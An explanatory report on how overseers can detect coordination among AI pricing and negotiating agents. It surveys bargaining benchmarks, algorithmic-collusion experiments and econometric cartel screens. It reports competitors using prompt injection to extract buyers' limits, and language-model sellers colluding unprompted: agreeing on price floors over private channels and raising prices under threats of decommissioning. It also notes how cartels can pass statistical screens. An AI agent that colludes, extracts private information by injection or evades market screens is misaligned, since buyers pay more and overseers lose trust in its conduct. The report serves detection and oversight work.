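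Some competitors used prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a message so that the other side's agent would follow it. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that AI agents are easy to trick into revealing private information. One of the better clues to coordination is a price from B that exactly matches a limit the buyer disclosed only to A. This clue is weaker if the buyer also uses an AI agent, because B may have extracted the limit from that agent.

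A weak buyer's agent can also make an ordinary seller appear to be colluding with others, because the buyer pays more. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2 per cent more in retail price negotiations. One agent agreed to pay 900 dollars for an iPhone that its user had hoped to buy for 500.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that an AI agent keeps to an assigned personality better than a person does. It can stay warm with a hostile counterpart, and a bad negotiation doesn't affect its mood in the next. If they are right, a change of manner between two similar sales is more telling in an agent than in a human salesperson. They also warn that the same assigned personality may produce different behavior on another base model, so an agent's behavior needs a new baseline when a dealer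 changes the base model.

### How people treat an AI counterpart

People bargain differently when they think the other side is an AI system. Fu and colleagues ran an experiment in Osaka in March 2026 with 78 people. A third of them played against one another and the rest against GPT-5.4. One side proposed a split of 100 points, and the other could accept it or make a counter-proposal. If the first side rejected the counter-proposal, it could make one last offer. Each delay cut the first side's points by 40 per cent and the second side's by 60 per cent.

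People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 games with a person, but in only 9 of 130 with GPT-5.4. They were no harsher as responders, accepting 85 per cent of offers below half from people and 86 per cent from GPT-5.4. In a third group, where the AI agent's earnings could affect another participant's pay, people accepted 98 per cent of such offers. This group is closer to the van market, where an agent earns money for its dealer. Over the ten rounds, people also lowered their opening offers and became more willing to accept low ones, so experienced buyers may need a separate baseline.

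GPT-5.4 accepted 84 per cent of people's opening offers, and refusing usually hurt it. In the ordinary games against people, it turned down 20 opening offers, and each time its counter-proposal would have left it with less than the offer it rejected. It made these sacrifices with no partner to benefit, so A's similar refusal to move in the van market might not have been a sacrifice for a partner.

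Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of being labelled as AI. All 2,234 participants in their online experiment were human, but the screen presented each opponent as either human or AI. Groups of three split 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split without the third. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less per round than those labelled human. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, the opening offer averaged 3.3 points for the one labelled human and 2.4 for the one labelled AI. Smaller shares within deals accounted for 71 per cent of the earnings gap, and exclusion from deals accounted for the rest. Describing the AI players as delegates of humans, instead of independent agents, did not reliably narrow the gap.

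A buyer's behaviour shapes the agents' replies, which makes coordination harder for an overseer to identify. Suppose a buyer opens at 9,800 dollars with human sellers but at 9,300 with AI agents, and that B and C both tend to split the difference. B's opening demand is 12,400 dollars, so the midpoint falls from 11,100 to 10,850. C's midpoint also falls by 250 dollars. If the marketplace starts to label its AI sellers, B and C may cut their prices by the same amount on the same day without either knowing that the other exists. Tone can have a similar effect. All 13 models in TERMS-Bench took a smaller share of the range when the counterpart's messages hinted at its stance than when they revealed little.

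Buyers also carry the effects of one negotiation into the next. Someone who has just heard A ask for 14,000 dollars may bid higher for B's van or write to B in a friendlier tone, and B's replies will then change even if B knows nothing about A. So if B's average price is different when A is in the market, that is weak evidence about B. Comparing B's replies to similar bids and messages with and without A in the market gives better evidence.

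### Building a baseline

The newest of these tests covered models from the first half of 2026, and none used the dealers' own instructions, so an overseer will usually have to build a baseline for the agents under suspicion. The basic method is to run each agent alone against many counterparts whose reservation prices the overseer has set. The overseer can then work out how much of the bargaining range the agent took and whether a refusal gave up a profitable sale. Ordinary sales records rarely contain this information.

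1. Run the agent as its principal does, with the same model version, instructions, price floor and degree of randomness. Zhang and colleagues turned randomness down to zero and ran each case once, so their results do not show how much one model varies when it meets the same counterpart twice.
2. Vary the counterparts. Some should be able to pay well above the agent's reservation price, and others should have limits below it, so that no deal is possible. They should also differ in patience, tone and opening bid, and in whether they speak first.
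3. Leave other sellers out at first. Then add runs in which the counterpart quotes the price of an unrelated seller, because independent agents respond to competition too.
4. Record the amount and time of every offer, as well as who accepted or walked away.
5. Give the same base model plain selling instructions and run it against the same counterparts. Any difference in conduct comes from what the principal added.
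6. Repeat some of the runs with people, and label the agent as the marketplace does. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest combining many runs between agents with a smaller number involving people, and using the latter to correct the former statistically.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough to produce a consistent winner. That number is a reasonable start for measuring averages but too small for detecting rare behaviour. An agent that does something in 1 per cent of its negotiations has a 13 per cent chance of never doing it in 200.

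The spread of the results matters as much as the average. Suppose that A comes down by 900 dollars on average over 200 runs with buyers like the one in the van case, but came down by only 200 dollars in the real sale. If A conceded 200 dollars or less in 40 of the runs, or one in five, the real sale was not unusual. If it did so in only one run, the sale deserves a closer look. The average can also match none of the individual results. An agent that concedes 1,800 dollars half the time and nothing the other half also averages 900 dollars.

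A baseline for vans may not hold for other goods. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their artificial prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, the eleven models they retested ranked much the same, but the stronger models tended to do better than before and the weaker ones worse. An overseer who wants to judge a particular price therefore needs runs with similar goods and price ranges.

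A baseline may also show that A is just as harsh when it is alone, and that it never sells to buyers who can pay only 12,000 dollars. This does not clear A's dealer, who may have given A a permanent harsh role or may overvalue the van. If the base model normally comes down to a price that buyers can pay in the runs with plain instructions, the harshness comes from the dealer's instructions, and the overseer can ask to see them.

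## How often pricing and bidding agents coordinate without being told to

Testing each agent alone shows how it treats buyers, but not how it responds to rivals it meets repeatedly. Agents from unconnected dealers may drift towards high prices together without being told to. The more often this happens, the less an overseer can infer about the dealers from high prices alone. Most of the research covers sellers that post a price and wait for customers, which is simpler than haggling, and it began with algorithms far cruder than language models.

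### Learning algorithms that kept prices high

Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market that many later experiments have reused. Each seller's product costs 1 to make. In every period both sellers post a price, and seller 1's share of the buyers is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the last 1 stands for people who buy from neither seller. The cheaper seller gets more of the buyers but not all of them, because the products differ. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, give two benchmarks for this market. If each seller sets the best price it can given the other's price, both charge 1.47 and each earns 22.29 per 100 buyers. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 on each product.

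Calvano's sellers used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge after each possible pair of prices in the previous period. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the profit from charging p in situation s, including profit in later periods. After each period the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, p) ← 0.85 × Q(s, p) + 0.15 × [profit + 0.95 × best entry in the new situation]

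When Keppo and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm for *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, they made each new estimate 85 per cent old estimate and 15 per cent latest experience, and valued profit one period later at 95 per cent of the same profit now. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. Because the estimates depend on the rival's last price, the algorithm can learn to charge less after a rival has cut its price.

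To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared profits with the two benchmarks:

profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner would. A seller that earns 28 per 100 buyers in this market scores 0.50.

According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, they punished it and then returned to the high price. They learned this very slowly. In the rebuilt version, training normally ended only after the algorithm's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. With one buyer a week, those periods would last more than 1,900 years.

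Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. Lee reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Software that merely tracked costs or demand better should have helped a lone adopter too, so the result suggests that the programs weakened competition between the stations, though it doesn't show how. Two stations might, for example, have bought the same product. Brown and MacKay (2023), whom Lee also cites, found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others, so a difference in speed can also lead to high prices.

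### Strategy or poor exploration

Den Boer and colleagues (2022) and Abada and Lambin (2023), whose objections Lee summarises, showed that outcomes that look collusive can arise because the algorithms explored too little. High prices therefore don't necessarily come from a strategy of punishment.

Suppose the agents for B and C learn by trial and error, and B tries 11,000 dollars only in a few early weeks, when C happens to be trying 10,500. B makes no sale, so its table records 11,000 as a bad price. As B's random trials become rarer, it may never find out that 11,000 would win every buyer now that C asks 11,700. C may have made the same mistake, in which case both stay at 11,700, although neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

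Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices depended on whether an algorithm also learned from counterfactual profits, meaning what its other prices would have earned in the same period. With that information, B would soon detect the sales it was missing.

Supporters of the collusion reading can point to how Calvano's algorithms responded to a price cut, although other strategies can produce the same price pattern. Another reply is that the distinction between colluding and merely missing a better price matters less than it seems. Abada and Lambin themselves, with two other economists, later proposed a broad definition that counts any supracompetitive outcome learning algorithms produce without human design, and Fish and colleagues adopt it. Keppo and colleagues similarly argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. Regulators therefore have good reason to care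 about both kinds of case, but an overseer deciding whether agents coordinated still needs the distinction. An agent that has merely missed a better price needs a better algorithm, while one that punishes price cuts can keep its rivals' prices high too.

The objection is easier to test with language models, because they are already trained and a researcher can try them in a market with no rivals. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 earned 99 per cent of the best possible profit in such a market in 96 per cent of the periods after the first hundred. The model that Keppo and colleagues used came within 1 per cent of the monopoly price. A model that can find the best price when it has no rivals is less likely to stay at a high price against rivals only because it has failed to find a better one.

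Agents can overprice even when they have rivals. Lee ran markets with four sellers, in which a single owner of all four products would charge 2.05. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all opened at 3.00, and in 4 of 20 runs they stayed there, each earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A cartel seeking profit would not choose this price, so an overseer should not assume that agents that write about cooperation have found a profitable way to cooperate.

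### The wording of an agent's instructions

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning agents in Calvano's market with language models. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating with the rival, reveal the demand formula or mention that the rival was also a machine. The agents could not exchange messages.

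The main experiment used GPT-4 and compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each, with 300 periods per run. One version ended by telling the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6 per 100 buyers, or 0.55 on the profit index.

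The second version changed the emphasis but added no information the agents lacked. When Fish and colleagues asked agents given the first version whether undercutting would sell more, the agents answered yes in all 20 cases. A dealer could write either version in good faith.

The agents' notes suggested that worry about price wars partly explained the high prices. To test this, the researchers returned to early periods of the finished runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked for a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. So the notes influence the price, but the effect is small compared with the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive level, which was about 0.22 even with the second version of the instructions. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which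 may have contributed to the change.

The agents also reacted only weakly to each other. With the first version, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. With the second version, the response was only about 0.002. Fish and colleagues regard the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is also consistent with mild competition.

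In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, which is 0.43 on the index. This profit was further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's, but still well above the competitive level.

Instructions about time can also affect prices if they are strong enough. When Fish and colleagues added a statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices hardly changed (1.685 on average, against 1.689 without it). Keppo and colleagues gave their short-sighted agents a stronger instruction to consider only immediate profit, and those agents priced competitively. An overseer who finds a mild phrase about quick sales in a dealer's instructions should not expect it to have the same effect.

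Bidding agents were even more sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should drive both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. The agents averaged a profit of 11.5 per cent of that value when their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when the instructions instead mentioned that higher bids win more often.

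### Sellers that can exchange messages

Private messages can greatly speed up collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, without being told to. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market, and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

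When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices is weaker evidence of collusion than agreeing on price floors. Sellers of identical goods with the same costs also charge the same price when they compete fiercely, and the published account does not give the matched prices. The agents may also have set the same prices because they were similar to one another. In a different experiment described on the same page, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of software the same name.

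Fish and colleagues mention a similar result from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In its 2026 experiment, language models could communicate through channels other than prices, and they used those channels to collude.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, directly compared sellers that could message one another with sellers that could not. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 to a buyer. Sellers posted asking prices, buyers posted bids, and a trade took place at the midpoint when a bid reached an asking price. In some sessions the sellers could write to one another once a round, and in some of those a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy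 profit margins.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price in dollars (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit in dollars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 613 (385 to 919) |
| Messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 451 (381 to 521) |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 378 (200 to 593) |

Sellers that could message each other asked for more, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Another model that read their private reasoning also found more signs of coordination. But the intervals for the trade price with and without messages overlap, and sellers with messages earned less on average, though that difference is uncertain too. High asking prices bring in little if buyers refuse them, and the buyers in this experiment could refuse and make counter-bids, whereas in Calvano's market a formula decides how many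 people buy.

Pressure from the chief executive raised prices much more clearly than messages did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it may have made each seller reluctant to lower its price even without coordination. If so, the pressure was a common cause of the high prices, and two dealers who separately threaten their agents this way could produce matching high prices without any contact between them.

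Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, all ten could trade at any price between $80 and $100. The van market has the same problem. Supply and demand may not determine a single competitive price within the bargaining range, so an overseer who picks the midpoint is assuming part of the conclusion.

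### The number of sellers

Economists expect tacit coordination to become harder as the number of sellers grows, because each has more to gain from undercutting. In Lee's example of a market with four sellers, each earns 0.20 per buyer if they all charge the monopoly price. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers from two to five, with ten runs for each number, using patient agents running on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Two sellers took 195 periods on average to settle on a stable price, three took 208 and four took 542. Five did not settle within 1,000 periods. Prices were 22 per cent above a competitive price of 1.47 with two sellers, 36 per cent above it with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

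But 1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. As more sellers join this market, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises. The table shows both benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' average price | Share of the gap between the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.801 | 73% |
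| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 1.632 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 1.514 | 26% |

Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, perhaps helped by its being a round number. With more than three sellers, prices fell, as the theory predicts. But the five agents, which Keppo and colleagues describe as failing to sustain collusion, still charged 15 per cent more than the competitive price for five sellers. That figure uses the lowest of the five prices in the last period, so the average was probably higher. An overseer who relies on a benchmark from a market with fewer sellers will miss cases like this.

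*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found a similar pattern in repeated Dutch auctions, where a platform posts a payout and each bidder decides when to accept it. The bidders were language models that could not communicate. When there were few bidders, the models often timed their acceptances so that prices ended up above the competitive level. As the number of bidders rose, the models went back to competing. This resembles haggling more than posted pricing does, because the agents coordinated on how long to hold out.

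Letting agents message each other may cancel out the protection that larger groups give against coordination. Anthropic's agents had a private channel and agreed on price floors in groups of up to eight, larger than any group Keppo and colleagues tested.

### Markets with different agents

Most of these experiments gave every seller the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows in theory how relying on the same pre-trained model can help two sellers collude. Real sellers often buy their models from different suppliers, and their agents may also differ in their goals and what they can see.

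Keppo and colleagues tested how differences between two agents affected the prices they set. When both agents took future profit into account and could see each other's past prices, prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level. This fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could not see the other's prices. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning algorithm, prices never stabilised and ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Model size had little effect on the final price. A large and a small version of the model together reached 21 per cent, but took more than twice as long as two large ones.

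The paper's title describes such collusion as fragile, but its own check with a newer model weakens that conclusion. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price. The average fell to 2.00 with one patient and one short-sighted agent, and to 2.09 with unequal access to prices, but both averages were still above the monopoly price of 1.92. Differences between agents may therefore reduce coordination and still leave buyers paying at least the monopoly price, though there were only five runs of each kind.

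Lee mixed the cheapest models from four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) and set them to reason as little as possible. They competed in markets of four sellers, with no messages, for 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The table gives the average profit index. Where the row and column name the same model, all four sellers used it. In the other cells, two sellers used the row's model and two used the column's.

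| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Claude** | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | 0.35 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

With one seller on each of the four models, the index was 0.02. Across all combinations, sellers scored at least 0.6 in 99 of 220 runs, or 45 per cent. This is a rough estimate of how often agents reach near-monopoly profits without being told to coordinate, but it depends heavily on the models. Sellers reached that threshold in 17 of 20 runs when they all used Claude and in 3 of 20 when each used a different model.

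The index can be low even when prices are high. The four GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average, so far above the monopoly price that they drove buyers away. An overseer who looked only at profits would mistake their low profits for a sign of competition.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce coordination. Across all combinations, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In Lee's markets, which models took part mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini opened at 3.00 and tended to settle high, and its partners often did too. Most of the differences between particular mixtures are too uncertain to rely on individually, though the drop in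 the market with all four models is better supported.

The agents rarely punished one another once prices had settled. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time. High prices lasted anyway, mostly because the agents stopped changing them. This fits restraint or inertia better than fear of retaliation, and it leaves open whether the agents had found a strategy or had stopped looking for a better price.

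Lee's results also bear on the good-cop/bad-cop tactic. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The Gemini sellers kept the market's price up, but the DeepSeek sellers earned more from it, with an index of 0.87 against 0.59. This happened without messages, a common owner or an instruction to play different roles, so if B does well because A is expensive, that alone does not show that anyone assigned them their parts. The van record is more extreme, however, because A asked for more than any buyer would pay, while the Gemini sellers still made sales at their higher price.

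### From posted prices to haggling

The experiments suggest that several conditions affect whether agents coordinate, and an overseer can check these conditions in a real market. Some of them work differently when agents haggle with one person, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments in that setting.

| Condition | Effect in the experiments | Difference in haggling |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages between sellers | Agreement on price floors within three rounds | Probably small, since sellers can agree on a floor for haggling too |
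| Sight of rivals' prices | Weaker coordination when one seller lacked it | Offers go to the buyer alone, unless the buyer or the marketplace passes them on |
| Repeated meetings | Usually needed for tacit coordination | One buyer may haggle for only a few rounds, but the same agents can meet over many buyers |
| More sellers | Lower prices above three sellers without messages | The buyer can look for another seller at any time |
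| Instructions | Small changes in wording had large effects | Dealers also set price floors and styles of negotiation |
| Different models | Higher or lower prices, depending on the models | Unknown |

The most important difference is probably that haggling is private. A seller that posts its price shows every rival whether it has undercut them. In the van market, B may never learn what C offered the buyer, so it cannot match C's price or punish C for a cut. Buyers do pass on rival offers, but they have a reason to understate them. Tacit coordination should therefore be harder for agents that haggle in private than for those that post prices. A marketplace that shows sellers one another's offers would remove this obstacle.

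The number of meetings matters more than the time that passes. Two patient agents in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues took 195 periods to settle. At one buyer a week, B and C would need almost four years, by which time their dealers would probably have replaced the models. On a marketplace where they share 50 buyers a day, they would need about four days. If they can send each other messages, a single long negotiation may be enough. Overseers who find coordinated offers in a new market with few sales should therefore suspect messages or common instructions before they suspect tacit learning.

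The profit index is also harder to use for haggling, because it needs a competitive price. Suppose baseline runs suggest B would sell to this buyer for $10,400 if its rivals were independent. The most B could get is the buyer's limit of $12,000, which is $1,600 more. B's actual price of $11,700 captures $1,300 of that difference, for an index of 0.81. If the baseline price were $11,400 instead, the index would be 0.50. The index's accuracy therefore depends on the baseline's, and the limit varies from buyer to buyer.

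Researchers have also begun to use Calvano's market to look for remedies, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). But a posted-price market has no opening demands, concessions or private conversations in which a harsh agent could prepare a buyer for a milder agent.

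## Screening records of offers

Most screens need more than the opening demands and final offers in the van record, and an overseer can rarely reconstruct the rest later. A marketplace that wants to screen its agents should record:

- every offer and counter-offer, with its exact time and the agent that made it, as well as any request for a price that an agent left unanswered
- what the agent could see when it made the offer, including rivals' offers, market prices and anything the buyer had said about other sellers
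- the item, in enough detail to value it, with an independent estimate of its price that day
- the buyer, under a code that stays the same from seller to seller, with the buyer's own bids and messages
- the deals that failed, with each side's last offer and who broke off
- the agent's model version, and the dates on which its dealer changed its instructions

Records of failed deals can hold the best evidence of coordination, but they are the easiest to lose because an ordinary sales database contains only sales. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, found signs of collusion among about 1,000 Japanese construction firms by studying auctions in which every first bid was too high and the firms had to bid again.

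Looking only at completed sales also distorts the results. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) shows that an investigator should select cases by facts the bidder knew before bidding. B knows its asking price before it makes an offer, but not whether the buyer will accept. If an overseer studies only B's completed sales, B's chance of success looks like 100 per cent, and B will seem to have passed up higher prices that were in fact risky.

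### Losing bids that ignore costs

Most cartel screens come from public procurement, where firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid wins. Van sellers are in a similar position, since each wants a high price but may lose the sale to a cheaper rival. The main difference is that a firm in a sealed auction bids once, while a haggling agent makes a series of offers, so an overseer has to decide whether to screen opening demands, final offers or concessions. Opening demands are the natural place to look for harsh and mild roles, and final offers for a common price floor.

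*Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Porter and Zona, 1993) examined bids for state highway contracts. Several members of a ring bid on most jobs, but only one bid seriously and the others submitted phony higher bids. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) reports that Porter and Zona fitted one statistical model to the identity of the lowest bidder and another to the ranking of all the bidders. If firms compete, costs should have the same effect in both models, but a firm that intends to lose has little reason to estimate its costs. The bids and ranks of firms outside the ring were related to their costs, while the ranking of the ring's higher bids was not.

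A's demand of 14,000 dollars resembles a phony bid. If A's demands don't vary with a van's mileage or condition, but other sellers' losing offers do, A is probably not trying to make a sale. But A may be a bad negotiator, as GPT-4o-mini was in TERMS-Bench.

The comparison also requires the investigator to know already who belongs to the conspiracy. For this reason, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, consider it useful for proving that a conspiracy exists but less useful as a screen.

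### Independence and exchangeability

Bajari and Ye's tests need no list of suspects. They start from two conditions that competing firms' bids should satisfy. Let b₁ to b_N be the bids of N firms, and let z stand for everything about their costs that the firms can all observe, such as each firm's distance from the site. G is the probability that the bids all fall at or below given levels, and Gᵢ is the same probability for firm i alone. Conditional independence means that

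G(b₁, …, b_N; z) = G₁(b₁; z) × … × G_N(b_N; z)

Once an investigator has accounted for the public facts, one firm's bid should not help predict another's. To test this, the investigator predicts each bid from the public facts and subtracts the prediction from the actual bid. The difference, called the residual, is the part of the bid that public facts do not explain. The residuals of competing firms should be uncorrelated.

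The other condition, exchangeability, concerns who the rivals are:

Gᵢ(b; z₁, …, z_N) = G_π(i)(b; z_π(1), …, z_π(N))

Here zᵢ is the public information about firm i, and π is any reordering of the firms. If two firms swapped locations and workloads, their bidding should swap too, because bids should depend on costs, not names. A firm breaks this condition if it bids aggressively against a nearby rival but gently against an equally close partner.

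Bajari and Ye applied both tests to 138 contracts for seal coating, a type of road maintenance, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They divided each bid by an engineer's estimate of the job's value and predicted the result from the firm's distance, its workload, its experience in the state, and the distance and spare capacity of its rivals. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met at least four times, four failed the independence test at the 5 per cent level. Firms 2 and 4 were the clearest case, with a correlation of −0.52 between their residuals over 67 shared contracts. Firms 2 and 5 failed the exchangeability test, and the owners of both had been punished for bid rigging in the 1980s.

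A negative correlation between two firms' bids is informative because a cost that the investigator has overlooked, such as a shared supplier's price, usually pushes both bids in the same direction and produces a positive correlation. Phony bidding can produce a negative one because one partner has to bid high when the other bids low. Agents that take turns playing harsh and mild roles should produce the same effect.

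A failed test can also reflect the investigator's ignorance of the trade. Bajari and Ye's first attempt left out the firms' experience in each state, and many pairs of firms failed the test. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately said that knowing a state's regulations was important. Bajari and Ye ultimately accused no one. They asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were plausible, and the answers fit competition much better than collusion by either suspicious pair.

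Cartels can also pass both tests. If every firm works out its competitive bid and then submits 1.1 times that amount, the bids remain independent and exchangeable. In *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, Imhof (2017) applied the tests to a real cartel that included every firm and rigged every contract. The tests often failed to reject competition. Van dealers who agreed to add 10 per cent to all their prices would be just as hard to detect with these tests.

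The tests need variety in the public facts as well. Bajari and Ye prove that if those facts never change, a cartel of some bidders can produce exactly the same bids as competition among all the bidders. A record of offers on 200 vans is therefore more useful if the vans differ in age, mileage and distance from the buyer.

### Prices that hardly move

Cartel members have to agree on every price change, so they may change prices less often. The usual measure of price variability is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues calculated it for a cartel that sold frozen perch to the US Defense Department. When the cartel collapsed, the average price fell 16 per cent, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, but the coefficient of variation rose from 0.022 to 0.095. The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, though not enough to explain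 the change.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then looked for groups of neighbouring petrol stations with high and unusually steady prices among 279 stations in Louisville, Kentucky, and found none. This may mean that the stations were competing or that the screen missed something. An earlier screening effort, a unit that the US Department of Justice set up in the 1970s to investigate identical bids, did not uncover any conspiracies in six years. The researchers remained unsure whether screening was a good use of an agency's resources.

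Low variance is probably the simplest screen for a common price floor. Suppose B's final offers averaged 10,900 dollars in the spring with a standard deviation of 700, a coefficient of variation of 0.064. In the summer they average 11,800 dollars with a standard deviation of 120, and the coefficient falls to 0.010. If C's offers change the same way at the same time, the overseer has good reason to look closer. They should check the baseline first, because some agents settle near one figure without coordinating, as GPT-4.1-mini did in the house sales that Shah and colleagues studied.

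The same screen misses agents that play harsh and mild roles, and a harsh agent's offer can even hide a price floor. The three final offers in the van record, 13,800, 11,700 and 11,900 dollars, have a coefficient of variation of 0.093, which drops to 0.012 without A's offer of 13,800 dollars. An overseer who calculates the coefficient across all the sellers a buyer spoke to will see a wide range of prices, although the two realistic offers are only 200 dollars apart. It is safer to calculate it for each pair of sellers as well.

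Low variance is one of several collusive markers, which Harrington and Imhof define in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* as patterns more consistent with collusion than with competition. The consultancy Oxera (2018) lists three others: prices that move together more closely, steadier market shares, and prices that follow costs less closely. The last marker is well suited to detecting a price floor. If some of B's vans cost it 8,000 dollars and others cost it 10,000, but it sells them all for 11,700, something other than cost is determining the price.

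Harrington and Imhof also look for structural breaks, abrupt changes that may occur when a cartel forms, ends or is disrupted. Harrington (2015) writes in *Behavioral Screening* that prices often fall before a cartel forms and then climb, which gives the record a V shape. In a van market, the equivalent might be a month of deep discounts, after which several agents stop making concessions on the same day. An update to the agents' software could look the same, so the log needs to include the dates of updates.

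### Gaps next to the winning offer

Chassang and colleagues found a different pattern in about 7,000 city and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. For each bid they calculated the margin of victory or defeat:

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

The reserve price is the most the purchaser will pay. The margin Δ is negative when the firm won and positive when it lost. Competing firms should sometimes win or lose by very little, but very few of the margins were close to zero.

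This is suspicious because an isolated winner could have asked for more and still won. If a competing firm considers raising all its bids by a fraction ρ, the extra income from each contract should not outweigh the contracts it would lose. So its bids should satisfy

share won at actual bids ≥ (1 + ρ) × share it would have won at the higher bids

Suppose a firm wins 40 auctions out of 100. If it would still have won 38 by bidding 5 per cent more, its bids pass the test, because 1.05 × 38 is 39.9, which is less than 40. If it would still have won all 40, its bids fail, because 1.05 × 40 is 42. With so few auctions, the failure might be due to chance, so the full test allows for sampling error.

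The condition holds whatever the firms know about one another's costs, which makes it more robust than Bajari and Ye's tests, but it assumes that winning today doesn't change a firm's future costs. Japan's competition authority investigated four bidding rings in the national data, and in three of them the gap disappeared once the investigation began. In the fourth, the firms at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding. Chassang and colleagues stress that a firm can fail the test without colluding.

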